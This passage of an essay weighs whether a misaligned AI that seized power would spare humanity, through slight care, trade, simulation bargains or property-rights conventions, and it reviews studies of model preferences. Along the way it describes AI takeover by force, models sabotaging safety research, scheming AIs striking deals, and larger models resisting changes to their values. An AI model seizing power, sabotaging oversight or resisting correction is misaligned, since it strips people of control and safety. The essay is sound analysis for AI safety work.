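Christiano acknowledged that a tiny preference could also work against humans. An AI might slightly dislike them, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The peach commenter argued against Greenblatt that if a faint wish to preserve people counts, so do other faint wishes an AI could have picked up from its training, such as to cure cancer, make the world beautiful or maximise obedience to the law. The AI could rebuild Earth to satisfy those wishes and leave nobody on it.

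Greenblatt took this seriously but thought it unlikely to be a common cause of death. Many of these wishes concern the planet, and the AI could keep people elsewhere while it used Earth as it liked. He thought an AI that reflected on its strange wishes about the people now alive would probably come to want something less specific. The same argument could also count against slight care, since a wish to keep these particular eight billion people alive is very specific too. Slight care would have to come from a broader value, such as the respect Christiano describes for whatever weak creatures exist.

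An AI that learned a trace of kindness from people might also have learned a trace of spite, which some readers thought could be worse for humans than death. Christiano expects much less spite than kindness, because it is hard to see what an AI would gain from spite during training. Training AIs to compete against one another might be an exception.

The rival motives that seem hardest to rule out closely resemble kindness. Soares said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but that he would rather spend the same $5 helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship, if that were possible. An AI could similarly favour Habryka's idealised humans over real ones. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that an AI might satisfy its wish for humans with an imitation, as a child who wants a pet may settle for a plush toy.

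These examples show that the ranking still matters within the share. An AI could reserve a billionth of its resources for "humans" and use all of it on something no living person would choose. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the AI caring about what existing people want, not just wanting there to be humans. He thinks this kind of care is common in people and so not especially strange. That is reasonable, but it makes it matter even more that the sample includes only humans.

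### What current models appear to value

Language models offer a second sample of sorts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, using pairs drawn from a list of 500 statements such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a set of utilities to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest made circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested.

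In a further experiment, the researchers varied the quantities to see how models traded one thing for another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This bias is alarming, but the result is almost encouraging on the question of slight care, because GPT-4o gave even the lives it valued least far more than a billionth of the weight it gave those it valued most.

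Mazeika and colleagues also found that logarithmic curves often fitted these trade-offs very well, so going from 10 lives to 100 added about as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A curve of this shape gives humans a fixed share. But the models were choosing between outcomes and never had to divide a budget. The curve may also depend on how the question is asked. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models' ratings of how sums of money would feel were strongly curved when the models saw each sum alone, and nearly straight when they could compare sums. The second condition is closer to the situation of an AI deciding what to do with a galaxy, since it would be comparing options.

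*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how firm such preferences are by giving five models similar choices, sometimes with no writing task and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but the rate at which a model traded money for a human life was typically almost twice as high in one setting as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, and for none when it had no writing task.

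A factor of two makes little difference to an argument that requires only a billionth, but inconsistency about what counts as better could matter more. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41 per cent of cases, and in 59 per cent when it could reason first. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as failure. But the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both with and without reasoning, so greater capability does not seem to guarantee more consistent values.

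*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found more orderly preferences when twenty leading models chose which questions to answer. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Many of the preferences were hard to explain by what the developers had trained for. This gives some support to Christiano's view that minds are messy and pick up preferences along the way, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guess that acquiring preferences from whatever is around is mostly a human quirk. The finding also gives some support to Soares, since preferences that nobody intended can't be relied on.

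A model can also choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured what seven models preferred, including whose lives they would rather save. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know what was at stake preferred the text written for the outcome the model preferred 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, the promise stayed the same and only some of the prompts urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred the texts from those prompts 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could write better texts when urged to.

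*Value Leakage* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Models in the study did a task that led to a donation, and how long they kept trying depended on who would receive the money. In 106 of 850 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still working when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. A model's values may affect whether it persists more than how well it writes. Either way, a stated preference for saving lives does not show how much a model would do to save them.

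All of this is weak evidence about an AI that has taken over. Nobody has measured a model that could act on its preferences across a whole planet, or that had to give up anything it wanted on that scale. Yudkowsky similarly points out that an easy-going friend who seems to have no ambition to rule the universe has never been offered the chance. Current models have also been trained heavily to give answers people approve of, and a more capable successor might revise its values after thinking about them. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which would help preserve any care they had for humans, along with their other values.

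An AI that took over would not be a typical model. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, so an AI that had seized the world by force must have lacked that dislike or overridden it. It might still care slightly about the people it defeated, but the average model's answers are a poor guide to whether it would.

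## Whether trade could buy human survival

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if it got something it wanted in return. The people themselves might have something to trade. If they don't, aliens might trade for their survival, or humans in some other part of reality where things went better might do so.

### What living humans could sell

The hope that humans could survive by trading with a misaligned AI usually rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that a party that is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI illustrates the principle with two countries that make hotdogs and buns.

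| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gains even though it is faster at both jobs, because it could bake 22 buns in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs, while Sylvania could bake only 15 in the time it takes Sylvania to make ten.

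Yudkowsky accepts all this but denies that it protects the weaker party. Trade saved Freedonia one hour, but if seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two, Freedonia would do better to seize them. He points out that horses went to glue factories after cars arrived, and that to Europeans, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land. Trade would save Earth's sunlight only if people could use it to make more of what the AI wants than the AI could, which he thinks would be rather odd.

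*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects instead that Ricardo's model assumes each country owns itself and can walk away, because countries trade only if both do better than they would alone. Horses never had that freedom. If England's ruler had conquered Portugal and ordered everyone there to make wine, the ruler would still want to divide the work efficiently, but the fate of the Portuguese would depend on what the ruler wanted. A conqueror can also take both the land and the labour. Even if people made better use of their sunlight than a superintelligence would, the superintelligence could probably force them to work for it.

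People free to sell their work might still not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the pay covers what anyone needs. Suppose an AI could do a person's job with one watt of computing, a hundredth of what a human body uses. It would never pay more for that job than the watt was worth, and a person with no other income would starve. Someone who owned a field could live off it and treat the wage as a bonus. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have guarantees protecting them, and that trade adds no security for people who don't.

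### Deals struck before a takeover

Humans have more to offer while they still control the computers that AIs run on. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concedes that a powerful AI that wants as much as it can get would ignore an offer and try to take over. It proposes offering deals to an earlier generation of misaligned models, each with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable successors will soon replace such a model, and they may want quite different things, so the earlier model has some reason to help humans stay in charge.

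A misaligned AI could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In return, humans would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of eventually getting everything it wants by scheming. It believes that if it helps humans instead, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of honouring the deal. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, a promised share s of the future is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × s, or 0.4s, so it should accept any share above 2.5 per cent. If its chance of succeeding by scheming were 50 per cent, it would need more than 125 per cent, so no offer could be enough.

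*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if AI develops very fast, there may be little time between models too weak to need a deal and models too strong to accept one. Making an offer is also difficult, because nobody alive has the authority to commit the resources of the far future, and an AI company may not be able to promise much more than money. An AI's promise not to take over is also hard to trade for, because people can't immediately check whether it is sincere.

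Waiting can rule out some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. Two parties that might each lose can agree that the winner will look after the loser, but a party that already knows it has won has no reason to make that agreement.

There is a little evidence about how models respond to offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving them, and in some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude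 raise its objection with Fish. Researchers also routinely deceive models in safety tests, so a model has good reason to doubt later offers.

Humans might instead try to settle with an AI strong enough to beat them. Fighting is destructive, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing to roughly the division a war would have produced. Goldstein (2025) applies this model of war to AIs with broadly human abilities. He argues that a settlement could fail because the sides misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep to it.

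A successful settlement could still leave people much worse off than they are today. An AI that was certain to win a war would give up no more than it would lose by fighting. If fighting would use up 0.01 per cent of its resources, people could get at most that share. On Earth, that would be about 15,000 square kilometres of land. Eight billion people there would live at more than ten times the density of Manila, with nowhere to grow food. The same share of the reachable universe would be two million galaxies, but people would need food before the AI could reach those galaxies. If the AI kept growing stronger, it would lose less and less by fighting, so it could later demand better terms.

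### Aliens who might pay later

After a takeover, the AI could take whatever people had left to offer, so someone else would have to offer it something for their survival. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* includes aliens among the possible trading partners. An AI spreading through space might meet a civilisation that would give it resources in exchange for humans, perhaps out of sympathy because that civilisation had narrowly avoided the same mistake.

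The buyers would probably have enough resources to trade for human survival. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guesses that naturally evolved life will control about half of all resources. He thinks even if it controlled only a thousandth, preventing the worst of the killing would take fairly few resources, because evolved species would care about not being exterminated and some would help others.

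Aliens who might buy humans would take a long time to arrive. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens approached each other at almost the speed of light, they would need about 50 million years to meet. An AI that was keeping humans only to sell them would have little reason to maintain a living population for that long, since it could scan people's brains, store the scans and use the planet for something else.

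If an AI sold humans to aliens, Soares thinks it would most likely sell stored scans of them. Somebody might eventually run the scans, but everyone on Earth would have died by then, and their second life would depend on what the buyer wanted. Aliens could save people's lives now only if the AI expected them to pay enough extra for a population that had never been stored.

### Trade without contact

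Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Suppose two copies of a program are running in separate rooms. Each can take $1 for itself or have $10 sent to the other. Each knows that the other is running the same code on the same problem and will therefore make the same choice. They get $10 each if both send the money and $1 each if both take the dollar.

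Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action will cause. It should therefore take the dollar, since nothing it does can change what happens in the other room. Under other theories, it should send the $10, because its copy will make the same choice. The same reasoning can apply to agents that aren't copies, provided each can predict the other well enough to make its own choice depend on what the other would do.

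To save humanity, the trade would have to be between an AI that has taken over and humans somewhere else who never lost control. Many people in this debate assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. In some branches, humans build an AI that shares their values. Those humans could use a few of their planets to make whatever a misaligned AI in another branch wants (paperclips, in the standard example), as long as that AI would spare the people in its own branch. The misaligned AI would never see the paperclips, so the trade would work only if it cared how many exist in other branches.

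### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's proposal adds simulations, which could give even an AI that follows causal decision theory a reason to cooperate. Humans who had succeeded would simulate many societies about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI could not tell it was in a simulation. When a misaligned AI took over one of these societies, the humans would watch what it did.

To earn the reward, the AI would have to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. Then, before it became clever enough to work out whether it was in a simulation, it would have to rewrite its own code so that it would never harm people and would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The humans outside the simulation would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people, or started testing whether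 its world was real, could expect at best a server to run on.

An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing which situation it was in. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one if it is not:

expected gain = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Sparing humans pays off if p, the probability that the AI is in a simulation, is above one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. At 50 per cent, the expected gain is four and a half planets. Matolcsi thinks p could be high, because one successful civilisation could run many simulations. The AI could still conquer the rest of the universe. It would eventually become confident that its world was real, but by then it would have bound itself to leave people alone.

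Matolcsi would give the AI fewer planets for worse treatment of humans. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed during its takeover. He would give it two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free, or if it destroyed everyone's body but ran uploads that had similar experiences. Improvements to Earth that the inhabitants didn't mind could earn the AI another ten.

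Sparing Earth may also delay the AI's expansion, which could lose it far more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its resources, allowing for the possibility that aliens would claim whatever it was slow to reach. If humans keep control in 10 per cent of worlds and AIs take over in the rest, the humans have to compensate nine times as many AIs, so they need to give up about one part in 11 million of what they own. Matolcsi thinks enough people would care about saving their friends and families to raise one part in ten million.

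He illustrates this by imagining the universe divided equally among everyone alive today. Just 80 people would then own one part in 100 million of it. If nine worlds were lost for each one won, buying human survival would take the entire shares of 720 people, still a small number out of eight billion.

### Who pays, and why for these people

Soares had argued in an earlier post that clever decision theory would not make an AI generous. An AI won't hand over half the universe for a promise of less than half, so Matolcsi asks for one planet and offers ten. But Soares thinks the simulations add nothing. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds, it should care about the total amount offered and how much weight the worlds offering it have, not how many copies of itself somebody runs. This leaves an ordinary offer from surviving humans, and Soares doubts that they could give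 enough.

His objection depends on how rare the survivors are. He suggests that in a branch where humanity is heading for disaster, its fate may already be nearly certain. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) would succeed. That is more than the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could not give one star for each failed branch even if they traded away everything they had. He uses 75 to mark the point at which the survivors would run out of stars to trade, not as an estimate of how many lucky events success would take.

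Greenblatt replied that the odds can't be anywhere near that bad if anyone's work on AI safety matters. Whether Soares was born depended on quantum events a few decades ago. If his work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, humans must survive in at least roughly one in ten billion of the branches that split off before his birth. Matolcsi added that if Soares thought nobody could change the odds by that much, he would do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events could probably save humanity if they started 50 years ago, because different people would be born. He was unsure whether they could if they started today.

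If there is only one survivor for every ten billion failures, each survivor could still easily buy ten billion planets. But a month's delay loses each AI about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach, so compensating ten billion AIs would take a sixth of everything a survivor owned. Compensating them for a year's delay would take twice what it owned. Uploading people would set each AI back by only about a trillionth, so compensation would take 1 per cent of what a survivor owned. Survivors this rare could pay for people to become software much more easily than for people to keep their planet.

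Soares also asked why anyone would save these particular people. Humans whose branch split from this one last year would remember them, but few such humans survive if this branch was already doomed by then. More humans survive in branches that split off centuries ago, but they would have countless other lost populations to consider. Greenblatt suggested something like an insurance pool, in which civilisations that do not yet know whether they will succeed commit to rescuing those that fail. Soares replied that members would have to contribute a lot, because whatever makes alignment hard for one probably makes it hard for the others.

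Soares initially thought that distant rescuers would also waste most of their money on civilisations that had never existed, because they couldn't tell which ones had. Matolcsi changed Soares's mind while the two were negotiating the terms of a bet, by arguing that the rescuers could look for real species in their own part of the universe that were about to lose control to an AI. But Soares thought this turned the scheme back into a sale to local aliens, because rescuers who were already there could reveal themselves and buy the people directly.

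People who survived might also decide not to keep their side of the trade. Matolcsi admits that a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible across all worlds, should reject a trade that gives up ten planets to save one. He would make the trade anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he wants to bind his future self to that decision. Another participant, Wei Dai, compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of the money. Shlegeris advised him to promise only to think carefully about the trade, since acausal trade could also expose people to threats.

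Habryka questioned whether trading with an AI in another universe would be the best way to help the humans there. It seemed much easier to him for humans who had succeeded to recreate an Earth in their own universe. He also pointed out that trade only lets humans who succeed help those who fail, and doesn't make success more common. That is a good reason not to treat trade as a substitute for alignment, though it doesn't show that people in a failed world would get nothing.

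### Whether the AI would reason this way in time

An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it had never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI this dismissive of abstract arguments would not be able to take over, but he notes that some people are very shrewd about politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously.

*A taxonomy of barriers* gives a more careful reason for an AI to ignore simulations. If its whole world is fake, the AI probably can't do much to improve its situation, so it should act as if the world is roughly what it appears to be. Matolcsi's reward is meant to change this by giving a simulated AI something to gain. The reward works only if the AI thinks humans like Matolcsi are more likely to be running the simulation than someone who wants the AI to do something else.

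According to Soares, the simulations fail with both kinds of AI they might be meant for. If an AI cares about the universe as a whole, the number of simulations doesn't matter to it. If it cares only about its own experiences, then creating many copies that do badly unless they cooperate is a threat, and a sensible agent ignores threats so that nobody gains by making them. Matolcsi answers that he isn't threatening anyone, because even an AI that refused would get a server. He also doubts that the first AI to take over will be an ideal reasoner. Many people follow something like causal decision theory, and an AI that did so might be swayed by a high chance of being simulated. Soares thinks getting an AI to be unreasonable in just the right way would be about as hard as aligning it.

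The AI would also have to accept the argument early. During a takeover, it might gain so much by acting quickly that losing some of Matolcsi's ten planets would hardly matter. Afterwards, it would need to make a lasting change to its own goals while it was still too limited to detect a simulation. This would mean solving a version of the alignment problem, and Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed.

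An AI that first thought about acausal trade a century after its takeover might find that no humans were left to spare. To keep the option of trading later, it could quickly scan people's brains and bring them back when it found a trading partner. Habryka thinks this is more plausible than the AI leaving everyone alive.

### Rival bidders

Other parties might want Earth too. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that is willing to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here turns one planet into staples. Such AIs would compete with the humans who want to save Earth. Matolcsi doubts that the AIs would win, because an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one, while some humans would give up far more than one to save Earth.

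Misaligned AIs could also run simulations. Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Matolcsi, suggested that an AI that had conquered the universe might simulate many young AIs to reassure them that nobody would reward them for being kind. If humans and AIs each ran a million simulations in every world they controlled, and AIs controlled nine worlds out of ten, AIs would run nine simulations in ten. Humans could run more, but so could the AIs, which would have more resources. Matolcsi answers that the simulations themselves would take relatively few resources. The AIs would also have to offer more than the humans' reward, and he thinks they would struggle to do so. Bushnaq doubts that this contest would happen. He expects humanity to get a share roughly in proportion to its original chance of winning, and he doesn't know whether that would give humanity a billion years, a year or an hour.

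Some buyers might want humans for purposes of their own. Soares thinks few bidders would be friendly to people, and that a buyer might alter them to fit its idea of how such creatures should be. A collector might want a few dozen people to put on display, and a researcher might want only scans of them. Even a kind buyer might run copies of people in its own part of reality instead of trading with the AI to leave them alone, since it would then not have to give the AI anything. The people on Earth would then die, unless having a copy somewhere else counts as surviving.

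The AI could sell the same brain scans to all these buyers, since copying them takes almost no resources. But it can leave people free on Earth only if it gives up its other uses for the planet. A buyer who wanted that would have to pay enough to make up for the delay and for whatever anyone else would have paid for the planet without people on it.

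## Whether law and convention would protect humans

Unlike trade, a rule against theft and killing might save people even if nobody is willing to pay for their survival, as long as the AIs want the rule for their own protection. Many AIs with different goals would need some way to stop robbing and fighting one another. Robbing humans might weaken that arrangement, so even AIs that didn't care about people might leave them alone.

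By Greenblatt's definition, AIs that take over have seized effectively all power, so they must already have broken many human laws. It would be odd for them to take away people's say over the world and then respect people's claims to their houses and shares.

### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees there have few skills to sell and needn't share their neighbours' values, but they need neighbours who won't rob them. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on income from their property if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that modern societies prevent war and theft mainly through commitments and monitoring, which depend little on empathy. He recommended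 that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to change the law before any takeover. Today an AI is its developer's property, and a developer that finds it misaligned has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has little to lose by attacking first. In their model, each side can either attack, meaning try to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes ignoring the AIs as letting them go off and use Jupiter.

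| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might not change this. Suppose humans keep an AI working for them but treat it somewhat better than they have to. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. The 5,000 in the table is enough, but if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999, no such right could work. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of their share.

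Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and each trade would leave both sides better off. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000 in the table, so an AI that expected more than 2,000 from future trade would rather keep the peace. It would still need to trust humans to do the same, since attacking remains the best response to an attack. Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that people could stay useful for a long time to an AI that was short of computer chips, but that an AI short of energy would seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

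Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, drops the assumption that AIs will want human labour. Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, imagines people who do no useful work and live entirely on rent and dividends. He thinks AIs with property of their own would still leave these people alone, because robbing them would make every AI worry that its own property might be taken next. He compares this to Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but Assadi argues that the main reason they don't is that nobody would then trust that their own property was safe.

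### When robbing humans would not pay

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace explained how such a rule could hold. Law works when a large group commits itself to siding with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit most of the group without being reported, and everyone they approach risks punishment for listening. If they succeed, they belong to a smaller group that has just shown how easily a majority can rob a minority.

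Whether an AI should join in depends on what it gains now and how much more it expects to lose later. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and the AIs could divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. An AI's yearly income would rise from y to y/(1 − h). Let p be the extra chance each year that it loses everything in a later seizure, and let r be the rate at which it discounts future income. Its future is worth y/r if it leaves humans alone and y/[(1 − h)(r + p)] if it robs them. It does better to leave them alone when

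p / r > h / (1 − h)

The table shows how large p must be for an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

| Share that humans own | Yearly risk of being robbed that would deter the AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 180 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 90% | 9 in 20 |

The rule protects people best when the AIs are patient and humans own little. If humans owned only a billionth of all property, a risk of one in 20 billion a year would be enough. But h has to include everything the AIs give up by leaving people in place, such as the factories they could otherwise build on Earth. The rule would be weakest early on, when humans still owned nearly everything and an AI had accumulated little that others could steal.

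An AI that seized property could also lose income because others stopped working and investing. Assadi's example is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private property after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the people whose property the Bolsheviks seized produced the food and goods. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that people who produced nothing would have no output to withhold.

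The argument therefore depends on p, the risk to the AIs themselves. A very small risk could be enough to protect humans, but if robbing them did not put any AI in more danger, the rule would not protect humans.

### A rule that leaves humans out

Assadi expects AIs to worry if humans are robbed, because they too will become obsolete. If there were three generations of AI, each more capable than the last, the oldest might still do some useful work but see that it will one day live on its savings, as humans do. If the others rob humans for being useless, it has reason to expect the same treatment. The most capable AIs might feel safe but still need the weaker ones, which could refuse to work or demand higher wages.

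Filan doubted that the strongest AIs would always need the weaker ones. They could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. AIs would also have less to fear if they could avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi answered that people might be able to upgrade themselves too.

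A more basic objection is that the AIs could agree not to rob one another and leave humans out of the agreement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. An AI that took humans' property might likewise seem trustworthy to other AIs. If those AIs could inspect its mind, they might not have to judge it by its past behaviour. Assadi doubts that inspection would solve the problem of trust, because neural networks are hard to understand and an AI could hide a back door in a system it helped to build.

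Grace recognised the danger of a clear line between humans and AIs. It would show potential robbers which side everyone else was likely to take, so they would have less recruiting to do. And if no line among the AIs was as clear, robbing humans would look like a special case rather than the first of many robberies. She thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot hybrids, and that having separate laws for humans and machines would be terrible.

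Assadi pointed out that very unequal parties often live under the same rules. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thought humans don't make such arrangements with ants because ants can't understand an offer. Filan replied that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, but people kill them anyway and don't spare them in the hope that AIs will then spare people. Assadi said that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs.

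The ice cream seller is a poor guide to how AIs would treat humans, because he has the same legal status as Amazon's customers and shareholders, who could imagine losing their own property if he lost his. No AI will ever become human, so AIs could take humans' property without setting a precedent that might later apply to themselves. They could not safely do the same to everyone who is obsolete, because any AI could become obsolete. Uploads and hybrids would blur the distinction between humans and AIs only if the AIs saw them as part of their own group.

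### Boundaries as common ground

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests that civilisations that can't communicate may still work out which norms most of them would support. A good candidate is to respect boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, by getting consent before crossing them. Critch thinks many kinds of mind would see the reason for this norm, because living things need boundaries to exist. An AI might then respect humans' boundaries even if it hadn't learned to do so from human culture and didn't fear any particular civilisation.

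Critch does not offer this as a solution to AI safety. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover or obey such norms, since people often don't obey them. A reviewer of his post also questioned whether humans' boundaries would count, since humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or might already be seen as violators because of how they treat animals.

Critch's later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), asks which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. One commenter objected that a civilisation might agree that stealing is wrong but say the question had treated stealing from its own members and stealing from outsiders as the same thing. Agreement on the general rule would not help humans if the civilisation saw them as outsiders.

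### Conquest and coexistence

Conquerors have often taken power without taking everything. Assadi notes that the ruling family of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles under British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. When the Mongols conquered China, they reportedly planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

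These conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Local princes made India easier to govern, and Chinese farmers could pay taxes. People whose work was worth nothing to an AI would have less to offer, so these cases support Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade more than Assadi's argument about precedent.

The Cherokees did much of what Hanson would advise a weaker people to do. They adopted modern farming and a government resembling the American one, and they made treaties with the United States. In the 1830s the government took their land anyway and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the removal was a mistake even in selfish terms, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the Indian Wars became worse. But while the seizure raised p for other tribes, it hardly raised it for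 the white landowners who had taken the land, because they had little reason to think their own farms would be next.

Slavery also coexisted for generations with secure property for free citizens. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated abolishing slavery because it endangered free people, but kept it. The danger was that enslaved people would rebel, not that slaveholders would be enslaved next. Humans would probably be much less able to threaten AIs that had already taken over.

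Assadi thinks the clearest case in which a conqueror benefited from taking everything is Tasmania, whose people had been cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years. British settlers killed many of them and removed most of the survivors to an island, where they gradually died. The Tasmanians had no central authority that could negotiate and had never shared a legal system with the British. AIs, by contrast, would start out within human legal systems and might come to depend on them.

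Starting out under the same law may not be enough, as the Cherokee treaties showed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding laws give mice most of the property and require humans to obey them. They expect the humans to end up in charge, though nobody can predict when or how. The example assumes that the humans lose nothing by changing the laws, which Assadi disputes. But it is a good reason not to expect legal ownership to last just because it came first.

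### If one AI is strong enough

None of this protects humans from a single AI that is more powerful than everyone else combined because, as Grace observes, such an AI is a majority by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that one AI will pull ahead, or that several will merge or build a joint successor. Even without a merger, three AIs that together held half the power could plan a seizure more easily than millions could.

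Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, and agrees that his argument would fail if that improvement produced one dominant AI. In the interview, he put the risk of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Having many AIs creates a different risk, because any of them might be the first to break the rule. Filan suggested that each might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is 39 per cent. Assadi replied that the others might stop it to protect the system. If they failed, they would have less reason to follow the rule themselves.

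### Protecting what people already own

If the convention held, it would protect whatever people owned when the AIs took over, but it would not help people who had lived on their wages and could no longer earn enough. Governments now tax the rich partly to support the poor, but people who had lost political power could not vote for that. They would have to rely on relatives, charity or any wealth their governments had been allowed to keep. The law would preserve the gap between rich and poor that existed at the time of the takeover.

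Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property in any case, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn. By the formula above, this makes humans safer, since there is less to take from them. Hanson acknowledges that richer robots could outbid people for scarce things such as homes with sea views.

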